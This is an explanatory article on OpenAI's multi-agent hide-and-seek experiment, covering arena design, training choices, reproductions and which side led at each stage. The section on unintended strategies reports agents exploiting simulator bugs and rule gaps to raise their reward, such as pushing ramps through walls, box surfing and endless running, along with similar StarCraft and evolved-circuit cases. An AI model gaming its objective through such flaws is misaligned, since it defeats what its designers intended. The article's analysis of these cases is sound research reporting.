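Walls probably help because they reduce the number of boxes a hider needs to complete a shelter. Suppose a hider happens to put any given box in the right place in one game out of 100. It will close a room with a single doorway by accident once in 100 games, but complete a three-box shelter only once in a million. In an arena without walls, every shelter takes several boxes. Three hiders can share the work, which may be why the larger teams got further in that arena. A shield is much easier to discover, since it takes only one box and blocks the seeker's view as soon as the hider is behind it.

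Once the hiders rely on shields, neither team has an incentive to learn the later strategies. Seekers have no closed shelter to climb into, so they have no use for ramps, and hiders gain nothing by locking them.

OpenAI compared random walls with no walls but did not try fixed walls in the main arena, so the table does not separate the benefit of varying the walls from the benefit of having them. The quadrant arena suggests that much of the benefit comes from having them, because its agents reached ramp defence even though its interior walls were fixed and only the doors moved. The table also gives only one count for each version. In the similar game that Kanitscheider and Edwards studied, only a quarter of runs with randomly placed objects reached ramp defence, so some of the differences between rows could be luck.

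Smaller details of the arena matter too. It needs a boundary, because in the early, unbounded version described in *AI Finds A Way*, the hiders always won by running away. Baker and colleagues also found that changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, or giving each agent its own lock instead of a team lock, could drastically increase the number of games the agents needed. They don't give reasons, but long boxes close wide gaps, and with individual locks a hider presumably couldn't move a box that its teammate had locked in the wrong place.

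### Different rewards

The early stages still appeared after at least one change to the hiders' reward. In one variant, Baker and colleagues put five food pellets near the centre of the arena. After the preparation phase, the hiders could earn extra reward from the food, but only while all of them were out of sight. The agents again went from running to forts, ramp use and ramp defence, and the hiders now built their forts around the food.

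In a harder variant, the outcome depended sharply on the size of the area the hiders had to enclose. Each food pellet disappeared when a hider came close, and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square, so the hiders had to enclose the whole square to keep eating safely. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to do this after about 15 billion samples of experience. When the sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, an increase of only 20 per cent, they needed about 45 billion. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

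In a third variant, the teams competed only over food. The seekers earned reward for collecting it, and the hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders instead used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Learning this took about 70 billion samples in a version that penalized hiders for standing near the outer walls after the preparation phase. It took half as many without the penalty and twice as many when the penalty applied throughout the game. Competition again led to inventive use of boxes, but no one could have predicted the specific use from the rules.

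Baker and colleagues also asked whether agents would learn to use objects without any opponent. They replaced the hide-and-seek reward with a bonus for novelty, equal to

0.1 / √N(S),

where N(S) is the number of times the agent has been in situation S. The first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth only 0.01, so the agent keeps looking for situations it has rarely been in.

The result depended on what counted as a situation. When only the positions of the boxes counted, a single agent moved around a lot and regularly pushed boxes. When the boxes' rotation and velocity also counted, it moved them much less, presumably because turning a box slightly was as novel as moving it across the arena. Movement was also low when the bonus covered everything the agent observed. A second novelty method, random network distillation, rewards an agent for reaching situations in which one network cannot yet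 predict another's output. It did only slightly better when applied to everything the agent observed.

Researchers who use such a bonus therefore have to decide in advance which features of the world are interesting. In hide-and-seek, the opponent's behaviour determines which uses of objects are worthwhile, so researchers don't have to choose. But the comparison measured only how far agents and boxes moved, which is a rough stand-in for useful behaviour.

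### Enough experience in each update

The agents also need a training method that can learn from rare successes. With the default batch of 64,000 chunks, each ten steps long, the agents learned ramp defence in 34 hours. With 32,000 chunks, they needed only slightly more games, but training took longer because it required more updates. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, they never learned it.

Baker and colleagues don't say why the smaller batches failed, but chance variation is a likely reason. Each update is based on an average over the chunks in a batch. If one chunk in 10,000 contains a seeker that happens to climb over a wall, a batch of 64,000 has about six such chunks on average, and a batch of 8,000 has 0.8. About 45 per cent of the smaller batches would contain none.

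Training with smaller batches still uses the rare successes, because it makes more updates from the same amount of play. But the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of chunks, so it is about 2.8 times as large with 8,000 chunks as with 64,000. Noise from other updates can then erase a weak tendency to climb before it is strong enough to earn reward regularly. Running and chasing are less vulnerable because almost every game contains examples of both.

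The game itself may not require batches as large as 32,000 chunks. Baker and colleagues list only one learning rate, the number that sets how far each update moves the policy. A lower rate spreads learning over more updates, which averages out more of the noise. It might have made the smaller batches work, though training would have been slower.

The critic's input also mattered. When the critic received only what the agent could observe, agents trained with the same amount of compute never got past ramp use.

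The sequence could plausibly stall at ramp defence. Suppose a hider locks a ramp at step 30, then shuts itself in its fort, where it can't see the ramp. A critic that receives the whole state still has the locked ramp in its input, so it predicts a higher reward from step 30 onwards and the hider gets credit at once. A critic that receives only the hider's view must store the lock in its memory, which training adjusts over stretches of only ten steps. If that information is lost, the critic's prediction will be the same whether the ramp is locked or free. The benefit will then show only when no seeker comes over the wall, perhaps at step 150, which is too late for the lock to get much credit.

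With a limited critic, blocking a doorway is easier to learn than ramp defence, because a hider in a closed room can observe that the room is closed. Baker and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the scale they tested, so agents with a limited critic might still have learned ramp defence with more compute.

Agents could reach ramp defence without self-attention, the part of the network that relates objects to one another. With a simpler network of similar size that just pooled the information about all objects, they needed more games but slightly less time, because each game required less computation.

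### Rebuilding the experiment

*SRL* reports the most faithful reproduction, in which agents went through the first four stages in OpenAI's arena. It also tried other available systems, but none could handle the batches of 320,000 steps (32,000 chunks) that it considered necessary. Agents trained on its own system reached ramp defence up to three times as fast as OpenAI had reported when ordinary processors ran the policy during games, and up to five times as fast when graphics processors did. Training with graphics processors also took fewer games, and *SRL* suggests this is because less of the training data went out of date because of delays in the system.

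*SRL* describes the original experiment as having four stages, although it had six, and does not report any training beyond ramp defence. OpenAI's agents needed another 270 million games after ramp defence to discover surfing, so the reproduction does not show whether surfing would have appeared again. The reproduction is also not fully independent, because Yi Wu was an author of both papers.

The same group then doubled the size of the playground but left the length of the game unchanged. The agents had the same short preparation phase to find objects that were further apart, and with equal computing power they took almost twice as long to start locking ramps. The group also doubled both the batch size and the number of machines. This halved the training time when ordinary processors ran the policy, but made little difference when graphics processors ran it. The faster run used more than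 15,000 processor cores and 32 graphics processors for training. Extra computing can therefore make up for a harder search, but not always. Researchers have also shortened training by other means, such as choosing the positions from which games start.

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) used simulated drones as agents in a much looser replication, *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*. Because drones can fly over walls, the researchers left out the ramps and built rooms with doors and windows that the hiders could block, with one movable object for each opening. They also designed a four-level curriculum in which the rooms became harder to secure as the hiders' reward improved.

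The agents reached only the first two stages, running and fort building. Kamal and colleagues also count seekers flying up through a window as "ramp use", but those seekers are not using a tool. Fort building was less of a discovery than in OpenAI's game, because the hiders earned a reward for each door or window they closed.

Hiders that started at the hardest level learned to run away but not to build. The easier levels may have helped the other hiders by giving them rooms that were simple to close, and varied layouts may have helped OpenAI's agents for the same reason. But the test lasted only 3.3 million steps. OpenAI's hiders began building after 25 million games of 240 steps, or 6 billion steps, so the run without a curriculum may have been too short for building to appear.

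The paper's claim about speed also mixes the two units. Kamal and colleagues report that their hiders built shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with approximately 25 million steps for OpenAI's, but the 25 million are complete games. Their comparison of batch sizes similarly sets 3,072 single steps against 64,000 chunks of ten steps. Correcting the units makes the new agents look even faster, with shelters appearing after about 2,600 times fewer steps than OpenAI's. But the new hiders earned reward for closing doors, so the result can't show how much faster they would have discovered the idea without that reward.

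Other researchers have rebuilt the game mainly to make it run faster. *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) presented Madrona, which simulates thousands of separate games at once on a graphics processor. The Madrona version of hide-and-seek, with three hiders and two seekers, ran at 1.9 million steps per second on a single consumer graphics card, about 270 times as fast as OpenAI's published code on a 32-thread desktop processor. Much of the old code's slowness came from the Python code that handled the rules and prepared the agents' observations outside the physics simulator.

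Shacklett and colleagues estimate that the 115 billion steps of the full sequence would take about a day and a half on one such card, including the time to train the policy. Forts and ramp use would appear in under four hours, compared with 40 days using the old code on the desktop processor. They project these times from the simulator's speed and do not report agents that learned any of the strategies.

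The projection could be wrong for two reasons. The top speed requires running about 32,000 games in parallel, and collecting that much play between updates can make each game less useful for learning. Madrona also has its own physics, and the last two stages could appear only if it had the same quirk that makes surfing possible in OpenAI's simulation.

### Games with nothing to build

Several recent studies use the name hide-and-seek for games in which the sequence could not appear. *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (Flavin and Sen, 2026) describes a simulator for tasks such as search and rescue, in which up to 20 searchers look for hidden people on a map. The simulator runs at up to 33 million steps per second with one searcher and about 7 million with ten. The trained agents were cooperating searchers, and the map has no boxes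 or ramps that hiders could use to change it.

In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the hider and seeker are small wheeled robots, some of them steered by people with a joystick. The hider privately follows one of several possible routes, and the seeker tries to work out which one. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) uses an even simpler game, in which a language model picks one of a few hiding places each round and an opponent searches the place the model is most likely to have chosen. Both games test how well a hider can remain unpredictable. Neither lets players turn objects into tools, so neither tests whether OpenAI's strategies would emerge again.

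### Starting with a pretrained model

The October 2026 study *AgentGarten* kept the movable objects from OpenAI's 2019 study but replaced the untrained network with a pretrained model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One hider plays against one seeker. The hider prepares the scene and then hands control to the seeker, so the two do not chase each other as the 2019 agents did.

The game runs in a physics simulator. A second AI model, adapted from a video generator, turns the shapes in front of each player into realistic first-person images. The player looks at an image, writes a short Python program to move or to handle an object, and then looks at new images to see what happened. It never receives the simulator's data, such as coordinates, or the other player's observations.

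The players practise in rounds of five games with different layouts. Each role has a "playbook" of short text files, which starts empty. Each file holds one lesson, and some include code. After each round, the hider and the seeker separately review the programs they wrote and the images they saw, identify what went wrong and add lessons. In the next round they read the accumulated files and decide which ones apply to the current scene. They carry over only this text from earlier rounds, whereas OpenAI's agents stored what they learned in the weights of their network.

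By round 4, hiders were moving panels to block an entrance and make a shelter. By round 10, seekers were carrying a ramp to an inner wall and climbing over it. One seeker jumped and fell short, then moved the ramp closer and tried again.

Rare accidents matter much less when the player is a model that has learned from text and images what ramps are for. It can plan to put one against a wall without first finding the move by chance among thousands of random movements. Its training data very likely also included accounts of OpenAI's experiment, which news outlets covered widely. The model still has to learn how to carry out the plan, such as how close to the wall the ramp must be.

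The paper compares the four and ten rounds with OpenAI's 25 million and 100 million games, but says these numbers do not give "a direct sample-efficiency ratio" because the pretrained players began with general knowledge that OpenAI's agents lacked, but had to work from images. The abstract is less cautious and presents the contrast between four rounds and millions as "a substantial gain in learning efficiency".

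Two further reasons to avoid the ratio are that it leaves out the enormous amount of pretraining data and that the milestones seem to mean different things. OpenAI's numbers mark roughly when a strategy became common across a huge variety of games, and some seeker had almost certainly got over a wall by accident long before the hundred-millionth game. The rounds in *AgentGarten* mark when a behaviour had appeared in one recorded run of a few dozen games.

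The study also does not describe a comparison run without playbooks, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed. A capable model might have built a shelter within 20 games simply by trying repeatedly. The evidence that playbooks help is better for four other tasks in the same paper, which have results for every round, although each result comes from a single attempt. For example, when two players had to drive cars past each other at a one-lane bridge, the time they needed fell from 71 seconds in the first round to 41 in the fourth.

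The paper gives no such series for hide-and-seek. It doesn't report how often either side won, how long the hiders stayed out of sight, or whether the hiders found a way to counter the ramps, as OpenAI's hiders did within about 10 million games. The seekers' success by round 10 means that a seeker could get over a wall, but the seekers may still have lost most of their games.

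## How did unintended strategies and simulator bugs affect the contest?

The researchers had already fixed the game at least once before the six stages emerged. In the earliest builds, the floor was endless and the hiders didn't need forts. According to *AI Finds A Way*, they grabbed a wall and ran backwards away from the seekers, holding it in front of them to block the view, and the hiders always won. The "wall" was probably a long box, since *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* mentions hiders who left the area while shielding themselves with boxes.

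### Running away forever

The published rules set no limit on how far a seeker can see, so distance alone would not have hidden anyone. The box did that, and the head start kept the seekers from getting around it. The early builds may have had different timings, but in the final game a hider can run for all 240 steps and a seeker for only 144. If both run in a straight line from the same place, the seeker fails to catch up as long as the hider moves at more than

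144 / 240 = 60 per cent

of the seeker's speed. A hider can therefore drag a heavy box and still get away.

It is unclear how often hiders learned to run endlessly with a box. According to the captions of OpenAI's 2019 videos, as reproduced by Packt Hub, they learned this only "in rare cases" when there was no penalty for leaving. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it as the normal outcome in the early builds. Both could be right if the captions describe a later build, or if hiders learned the trick in only a few training runs but were unbeatable in those.

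The researchers put walls around the play area and added a penalty for leaving it. *AI Finds A Way* suggests that the penalty was a backup in case agents got through the walls. These measures stopped hiders from running away, but hiders could still use a box as a shield. Baker and colleagues later tested one-against-one games without walls, and the hider again ran off behind a box.

### Ramps through walls and seekers in the air

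OpenAI warned under the heading "Surprising behaviors" that agents often exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways. The videos in that section showed endless running, box surfing and two tricks with ramps.

In one of the ramp tricks, hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, which sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Benson and Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* both reported this, and *AI Finds A Way* confirms it. The likely cause is that MuJoCo lets objects overlap slightly when they press together and then pushes them apart. If hiders force a ramp far enough into a wall, this correction can push it out on the far side.

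Pushing the ramps out of the arena is a better defence than locking them, because seekers need a ramp to get onto a box and can use a locked one. If hiders had been able to remove both ramps reliably, they would have prevented surfing from the start. Seekers did learn to surf in the main experiment, so the hiders evidently had not learned to do this reliably.

None of these accounts mentions a fix in the main arena, but in the simpler quadrant arena, agents lost reward for leaving the arena or taking an object outside it. The penalty for taking objects outside looks like a response to the ramp trick, although Baker and colleagues don't explain it.

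The seekers' trick was to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, which launched them upward. Tech Monitor (2019), which embedded OpenAI's post about the trick, said it gave the seekers a bird's-eye view of their opponents. Part of the launch may be ordinary physics, since a ball that rolls quickly up a slope also leaves the top with some upward speed. A ramp jammed against a wall might add height through the same faulty contact that lets ramps escape. Either way, the seekers need a ramp they can move, so ramp defence should stop both launching and climbing. OpenAI gives no figures for how often either trick occurred or how much it changed the score.

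### The seekers in the corner

The food-protection game, in which the teams compete only over food, had an outcome its designers did not expect, though no simulator bug caused it. Three hiders and two seekers play in a walled area that is empty except for seven elongated boxes. Fifty food pellets are scattered over a central square whose sides are two thirds as long as the arena's. Each pellet a seeker collects gives every seeker 3 points and takes 3 from every hider, so each seeker can gain up to 150 points and each hider can lose up to 150.

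A game lasts 200 steps. Only the hiders can move for the first 100, both teams can move for the next 40, and only the seekers can move for the last 60. The hiders therefore have to build something that keeps working while they stand still.

Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort covering as much of the food as possible. The hiders never did, perhaps because the perimeter was too long to enclose. The food square's sides were two-thirds as long as the arena's, so its perimeter was about 2.7 times the length of the arena's side. Seven boxes could enclose it only if each was about 38 per cent as long as the arena. In the variant with reappearing food, hiders with eight long boxes ignored the food once its square had sides a quarter as long as the arena's. A corner is much easier to close because the arena's walls already form two of its sides.

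After about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders had learned to trap the seekers in corners. The seekers could not act during the preparation phase, but the hiders could still move them. Two hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the third followed at a distance. As soon as the seekers were in place, the third hider grabbed a box and started closing the trap, leaving its teammates a way out. The hiders even learned to secure the trap with two long boxes. The researchers wrote that this behaviour was "completely surprising to us".

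They had also tried to keep the hiders near the food, by taking away a point when a hider came too close to the outer walls after the preparation phase. If this penalty applied at every step, a hider stuck beside a wall for the last 60 steps would lose 60 points, so it had good reason to get out of the corner in time. Changing the penalty changed both the speed of the discovery and the details of the method:

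| When the penalty applied | Samples needed | How the hiders did it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 35 billion | One hider stayed in the trap with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | All the hiders got out before the trap closed |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion | Hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box |

The slowest version took four times as long as the fastest, presumably because the penalty made the first clumsy attempts near the wall less rewarding. But the seekers ended up in the corner every time. The paper gives only one figure for each version, so the exact doubling may be partly due to chance.

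Seekers are also frozen at the start of the main game, and the hiders have boxes that the seekers can't unlock. The hiders could apparently use these to wall the seekers in, but that strategy is not among the six stages. It may be too slow when up to three seekers start in different places among interior walls. The hiders may also never have found it because building forts already earned them reward.

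### Which of these are bugs?

People use the word "exploit" for three kinds of behaviour. The first relies on a physics bug, where the simulator allows something that its physics should prevent, such as a solid ramp passing through a solid wall. The second relies on a gap in the rules, where the physics works as designed but the designers left out a limit they took for granted. The third is an unforeseen strategy, which stays within both the stated and the assumed limits but which the designers hadn't thought of.

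| What the agents did | Who benefits | Best description | What the designers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran away behind a box | Hiders | Gap in the rules | Added walls and a penalty |
| Pushed ramps out through a wall | Hiders | Physics bug | Mention no fix for the main arena |
| Launched themselves with a ramp | Seekers | Probably a physics bug | Mention no fix |
| Rode on a box | Seekers | Gap in the rules | Left it in the game |
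| Walled in the seekers | Hiders | Unforeseen strategy | Varied the wall penalty |

Box surfing is the most debatable entry. *AI Finds A Way* calls it a bug in the physics simulator, while the World Economic Forum article calls it "an unintended feature of the game world". The second description seems more accurate, because box surfing comes from how the researchers let agents move, not from MuJoCo's physics. They could have prevented it by turning off the force that moves an agent while the agent stands on a box it is holding.

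Whether an exploit counts as a flaw in the reward or in the environment can also depend on how the designers fix it. *AI Finds A Way* draws this distinction but describes it as fuzzy. In one of its examples, agents playing the video game StarCraft II learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought quite well, so the reward kept rising. The paper counts this as a flaw in the environment because the researchers changed how the area's boundary worked. If they had penalized the agents for leaving, the paper would have counted the behaviour as a flaw in the reward. Endless running fits both categories, since OpenAI changed both the arena and the reward.

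The same doubt applies to the corner trap. If the researchers had responded by fixing the seekers to the floor, it would be natural to say the original rules had a gap.

### Is exploiting the world just tool use?

There is a good case that box surfing was not an exploit. Tool users find uses for whatever is available, and a person who stands on a bucket isn't misusing it. Quanta Magazine pointed out that nothing in the algorithms prohibited climbing on boxes, and described surfing as a more innovative use of tools than the programmers had imagined. Baker, quoted by Engadget, suggested that such agents might one day solve problems that humans can't yet solve. An agent limited to solutions its designers had in mind would be little help with such problems.

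The agents also cannot tell the simulator's intended physics from its bugs, because they have never acted anywhere else. When a hider pushes a ramp into a corner and the ramp disappears, the hider learns this as part of how ramps normally behave.

An experiment with real hardware strengthens the objection but also shows its limits. *AI Finds A Way* recounts how Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. They withheld capacitors, which such a circuit normally needs to keep time. The algorithm found a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but it was a radio receiver amplifying signals from computers in the laboratory. The experiment used no simulator, so the circuit could not have exploited a simulator bug, but it would presumably have failed in a room without computers.

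A trick can therefore be real tool use and still be useless outside the simulator. Forts and ramps should in principle work with real boxes, but surfing depends on a push that a person standing on a crate couldn't produce. OpenAI seems to have seen surfing both as tool use and as a flaw. Its announcement, which The Sociable quoted, described the agents as "ultimately using tools in the environment to break our simulated physics", but Baker and colleagues listed surfing among the unwanted behaviours that better methods for generating environments should avoid.

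### A patch changes who can win

For the question of which side gains, it doesn't matter much whether a trick deserves admiration. Each one is an option for one of the teams, and removing an option can change the value of the game. Treating each team as a single player, one can write the value to the hiders as

V = max over hider strategies of ( min over seeker strategies of the hiders' average reward ),

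where the strategies may be random mixtures. If the designers remove a hider strategy, the maximum covers fewer possibilities, so V can fall or stay the same but never rise. If they remove a seeker strategy, V can only rise or stay the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that running away earns the hiders +1 against any seeker. Building a fort earns them +0.8 against seekers who can only chase and −0.2 against seekers who climb. The game's value to the hiders is +1, because they can always run. If the designers put a boundary around the arena, the value drops to −0.2. If they also remove the ramps, it rises to +0.8. The winning side changes twice, although no agent has become better or worse at hide-and-seek.

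Two of OpenAI's decisions favoured the seekers compared with the alternatives. The researchers set a boundary, which removed a hider strategy that had always won, and they left in box surfing, the seekers' answer to locked ramps. Neither choice was unreasonable, since children playing hide-and-seek also agree on how far they may go, and the researchers learned more by allowing surfing than they would have by forbidding it.

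The boundary also affected whether the agents could keep learning, since neither team can learn much from games that the hiders always win. The researchers closed a loophole that ended the contest but left surfing in place, which prolonged it. That makes sense in a study of how competition produces new strategies, but it means that the long exchange of moves and counter-moves is partly a product of their choices. The exchange is therefore weak evidence that neither side could have won for good under other reasonable rules. A training run with surfing disabled and everything else unchanged would help to show how much the seekers relied on it, but Baker and colleagues report no such run.

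## Which side was ahead at each stage?

The side that made the latest discovery was not always ahead. In a smaller version of the game with known scores for each stage, the hiders took the lead when they learned to build forts and kept it after the seeker learned to use the ramp. In OpenAI's main game, the hiders probably still led at the end of training, but their lead was shrinking.

### The score in the main game

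Baker and colleagues plotted the average reward per game over the whole of training. The reward axis has marks at −50, 0 and 50, whereas hiders who stay out of sight for all 144 scored steps earn +144. If nobody leaves the play area, hiders with a reward of r are out of sight for a fraction

p = (1 + r/144) / 2

of the scored time. A reward of +50 therefore means that they are hidden about 67 per cent of the time, and −50 means about 33 per cent. On average, neither team came close to the maximum at any stage.

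An average like this can combine very different games. If the hiders had a perfect fort in two games out of three and were in view throughout the third, they would average +48. Layouts and team sizes also varied between games, so some games were much harder for the hiders than others.

The hiders' reward kept falling even after they began locking their spare boxes, at 458 million episodes. Baker and colleagues think this was probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box. The seekers may also have been getting better at surfing, in which case the new defence could have slowed the hiders' losses without reversing them.

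*Ready or Not*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the hiders' last strategy "unbeatable". That may be true when the hiders finish their preparations, because seekers facing a closed fort, locked ramps and locked boxes have nothing left to move. But the average score also includes the games in which the hiders ran out of time.

Baker and colleagues thought that the published version of the game would probably not produce more than these six strategies. They may be right, but they had also expected ramp defence to be the last stage. The main run was too short to rule out a seventh strategy, because it ended less than 50 million episodes after surf defence appeared, and the seekers had needed 270 million to discover surfing. Even without a new strategy, the score could have kept changing as both teams improved at their existing ones. The final score is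 therefore not a good estimate of the value of the game.

### Scores from a smaller game

Chen, Xu and colleagues give approximate scores for each stage of their quadrant game in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*. Two hiders play against one seeker for 80 steps in an arena that has one box, one ramp and a room with a single door. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these receive the positions of everything, even behind walls.

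| Stage | Hiders' average reward per game | Approximate time out of sight | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | −20 | 29% | Seeker |
| Fort building | +30 | 81% | Hiders |
| Ramp use | +25 | 76% | Hiders |
| Ramp defence | +40 | 92% | Hiders |

The percentages assume that the preparation phase takes up 40 per cent of the game, as in OpenAI's main arena, which leaves 48 of the 80 steps scored. The hiders' final lead doesn't depend on this assumption, because even if all 80 steps counted, a reward of +40 would mean that they were out of sight three quarters of the time.

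When the seeker learned to use the ramp, the hiders' lead fell by only 5 points. The hiders' score is 2 points lower for each step they spend in view instead of out of sight, so the seeker gained an average of 2.5 steps of sight per game. It was still losing by a wide margin, although someone watching a recording of it dropping into a fort could easily conclude that the seekers had taken over.

The gain may be small partly because using a ramp takes time. Suppose the seeker needs 20 of the 48 scored steps to fetch the ramp and climb in, and then keeps a hider in view for the other 28. The hiders score 20 − 28 = −8 in that game. If they average +30 in games where the seeker fails to get in, an overall average of +25 means the seeker gets in only about 13 per cent of the time. The hiders also began to counter the ramp before the seeker could gain more from it.

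These scores were taken at turning points in training, not averaged over whole stages. Chen and colleagues end the first stage where the hiders' reward is lowest, the second where it peaks and the third where it reaches its next low. The +25 is therefore roughly the seeker's best result after the hiders had learned to build. The +40 was the score when the researchers chose to end the last stage, so the hiders might have improved further.

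Kamal and colleagues also found that fort building hurt the seekers in their game with simulated drones. They first trained seekers to chase hiders, then set them against hiders that could already build, and the seekers' reward fell steeply. But the two teams' rewards in that game are not exact opposites, so we can't tell from the drop which side was ahead.

### Why the equilibrium is known in the small game

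Chen and colleagues describe hide-and-seek as a game whose equilibrium policies are known. This claim is easier to support for their quadrant game, which is small enough to reason through, than for OpenAI's main arena. If the hiders lock the box in the only doorway and put the ramp out of the seeker's reach, the seeker can't get in. The hiders then earn the maximum reward at every scored step whatever the seeker does, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

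This reasoning works only if the hiders can always finish in time and nobody has overlooked a way in. OpenAI's researchers overlooked box surfing in their own arena. The risk is smaller in the quadrant game, where the only box is in the doorway and the seeker has none to ride.

With 48 scored steps, perfect hiders would earn +48, so hiders averaging +40 are still in view for about four steps per game. The hiders may sometimes make mistakes, or some starting positions may leave them too little time. Chen and colleagues took +40 to mean that training had reached the equilibrium. For their other test games, they estimated exploitability by training new opponents against fixed policies, but they did not do this for hide-and-seek.

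### Practising from chosen positions

Chen and colleagues wanted to reach the equilibrium with less training. Their method, Subgame Automatic Curriculum Learning, saves situations that arise during play and starts many later games from them. A hider can then practise closing the door from a position beside the box, without first getting there by chance.

They illustrate the benefit with a chain of rock-paper-scissors rounds. The first player earns +1, and the second −1, only if the first player wins every round. After any draw or loss, the game ends and both get zero. If both play at random, the first player wins ten rounds in a row in one of every 3¹⁰ = 59,049 games on average, so the players hardly ever get a reward to learn from.

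If they start at the last round instead, the first player earns the reward in one game out of three. Once they have learned what the last round is worth, they can start one round earlier, and so on back to the beginning. The practice they need then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, rather than tripling with each extra round.

Hide-and-seek has no numbered rounds, so the method has to choose useful starting positions in another way. It gives each saved situation s a weight of

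w(s) = α × (average change in V(s))² + variance of V(s),

where V(s) is the reward that the critics predict from that situation, counted from one side's point of view. The method trains several critics for each side. The first term is large when their predictions have changed a lot since the last update, and the second is large when they disagree. The number α sets the balance between the two terms, and in hide-and-seek it was 1. If the average prediction for a position rises from 10 to 16, the first term contributes 36. A position with a stable prediction on which all the critics agree gets a weight near zero.

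Situations with higher weights are more likely to become starting positions. About 70 per cent of training games start from a saved situation and the rest start normally, so the agents also keep practising the whole game. The method often placed the hiders inside the room during fort building and the seeker near the walls during ramp use.

Predictions can be stable even when the players haven't reached equilibrium. Before the seeker learns to use the ramp, the critics may all predict that a blocked doorway is safe, even though the hiders' score will later fall. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that when scores swing up and down, their weights favour practice that leads to the next turning point rather than to the equilibrium. This still speeds up training overall because each stage takes less time.

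With this method, the agents went through all four stages and reached the +40 mark with half as many samples as ordinary self-play with the same learning algorithm. The choice of starting positions affects how quickly the agents learn, but not which side the full game favours. The method also leads to an equilibrium of the original game, as long as training keeps including all the normal starting positions and the underlying algorithm converges to one.

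### Which rules help which side

The preparation phase would help the hiders much less if seekers could unlock objects that hiders had locked. The hiders would have to keep holding a box in a doorway or keep relocking it. Seekers can likewise lock a ramp beside the fort so that hiders can't move it, but only if the hiders have left it unlocked.

The value of the head start depends on how much the hiders have to do in it. In *SRL*, hiders learned ramp defence more slowly in the double-sized playground. This fits the explanation that small teams ran out of time to prepare against surfing, although it measures how hard the defence was to learn rather than the score.

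The head start is also less useful to the hider in *AgentGarten* because, unlike hiders in the main game, it cannot keep acting after the preparation phase, for instance to close a gap it missed.

The team reward favours the seekers, because a single visible hider costs the whole team its reward. Suppose each hider is out of sight 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All n hiders are then out of sight together for a fraction 0.9ⁿ of the time, which gives an average reward per scored step of

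2 × 0.9ⁿ − 1.

If each hider is hidden 90% of the time, independently of the others, the hiders' average reward per step is +0.80 for one hider, +0.46 for three and +0.06 for six. In practice, hiders in the same fort tend to be hidden or visible together, so adding a hider lowers the reward by less than this. More hiders can also do more work during the preparation phase. A lone hider can't be penalized because a teammate is seen, but it has to move and lock everything itself.

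The hiders would have a larger advantage if the preparation phase counted towards the score. They could then earn up to 96 points while the seekers could not move.

### More hiders, ramps and boxes

Baker and colleagues also tested trained agents, without further training, in games with more hiders, ramps or boxes than they had seen before. They measured the hiders' reward because these changes make it harder to build a safe shelter.

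The hiders' reward fell only gradually when there were four to six hiders instead of one to three. If they had hidden independently, their reward should have dropped quickly unless each was almost never seen. The gradual decline suggests that they often shared a shelter.

The hiders' reward also fell only gradually when the researchers raised the number of ramps from two to three or four, even though the hiders had to secure every extra ramp in the same preparation time. The reward axis for this test has marks from +10 to +50, a range that means the hiders were out of sight for 53 to 67 per cent of the scored time. Because the test includes games with the usual two ramps, it is the best available evidence that the hiders were still ahead in the main game after training.

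Extra boxes made even less difference, although the test went up to about 20. With that many, a lone hider would have fewer than five steps to reach and lock each box, so it could hardly prevent surfing by locking them all. Since the reward fell only slowly, seekers probably surfed into the fort in only a minority of games. But the extra boxes may also have blocked the seekers' view or got in their way.

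The seekers had no practice in these larger games either. With more training, they might have learned to make better use of a fourth ramp or a tenth spare box. The tests therefore show that the hiders' lead over those particular seekers was fairly robust, but not that the rules of the larger games favour hiders.

### Food as a measure of safety

In the variant with five food pellets, the hiders could eat only while they were all out of sight, so the amount they ate also gives a rough idea of how safe they were. Each pellet could earn them one extra point per step. With the main game's timing, they could earn up to 5 × 144 = 720 points from food, compared with 144 from hiding.

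Baker and colleagues report that the hiders ate less as the seekers learned to chase them, and more once they could build forts. The amount they ate levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, then rose again as the hiders learned to defend against them. As in the quadrant game, the seekers' use of ramps interrupted the hiders' progress but did not erase their earlier gains.

Hiders can eat more by building closer to the food as well as by staying safer, so food consumption is an imperfect measure of safety. If they were still getting better at building near the food when the seekers began using ramps, consumption could have stayed level even though the hiders spent more time in view.

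## Did the agents become more capable, or only better against each other?

The score shows which team is ahead, but not how good either team is. Hiders who average +0.2 might be experts facing expert seekers or beginners facing beginners. Tests outside the game suggest that the 2019 agents mostly got better at playing against each other. They carried some memory and perception over to new tasks, but little of their skill with boxes.

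### Why a flat score is ambiguous

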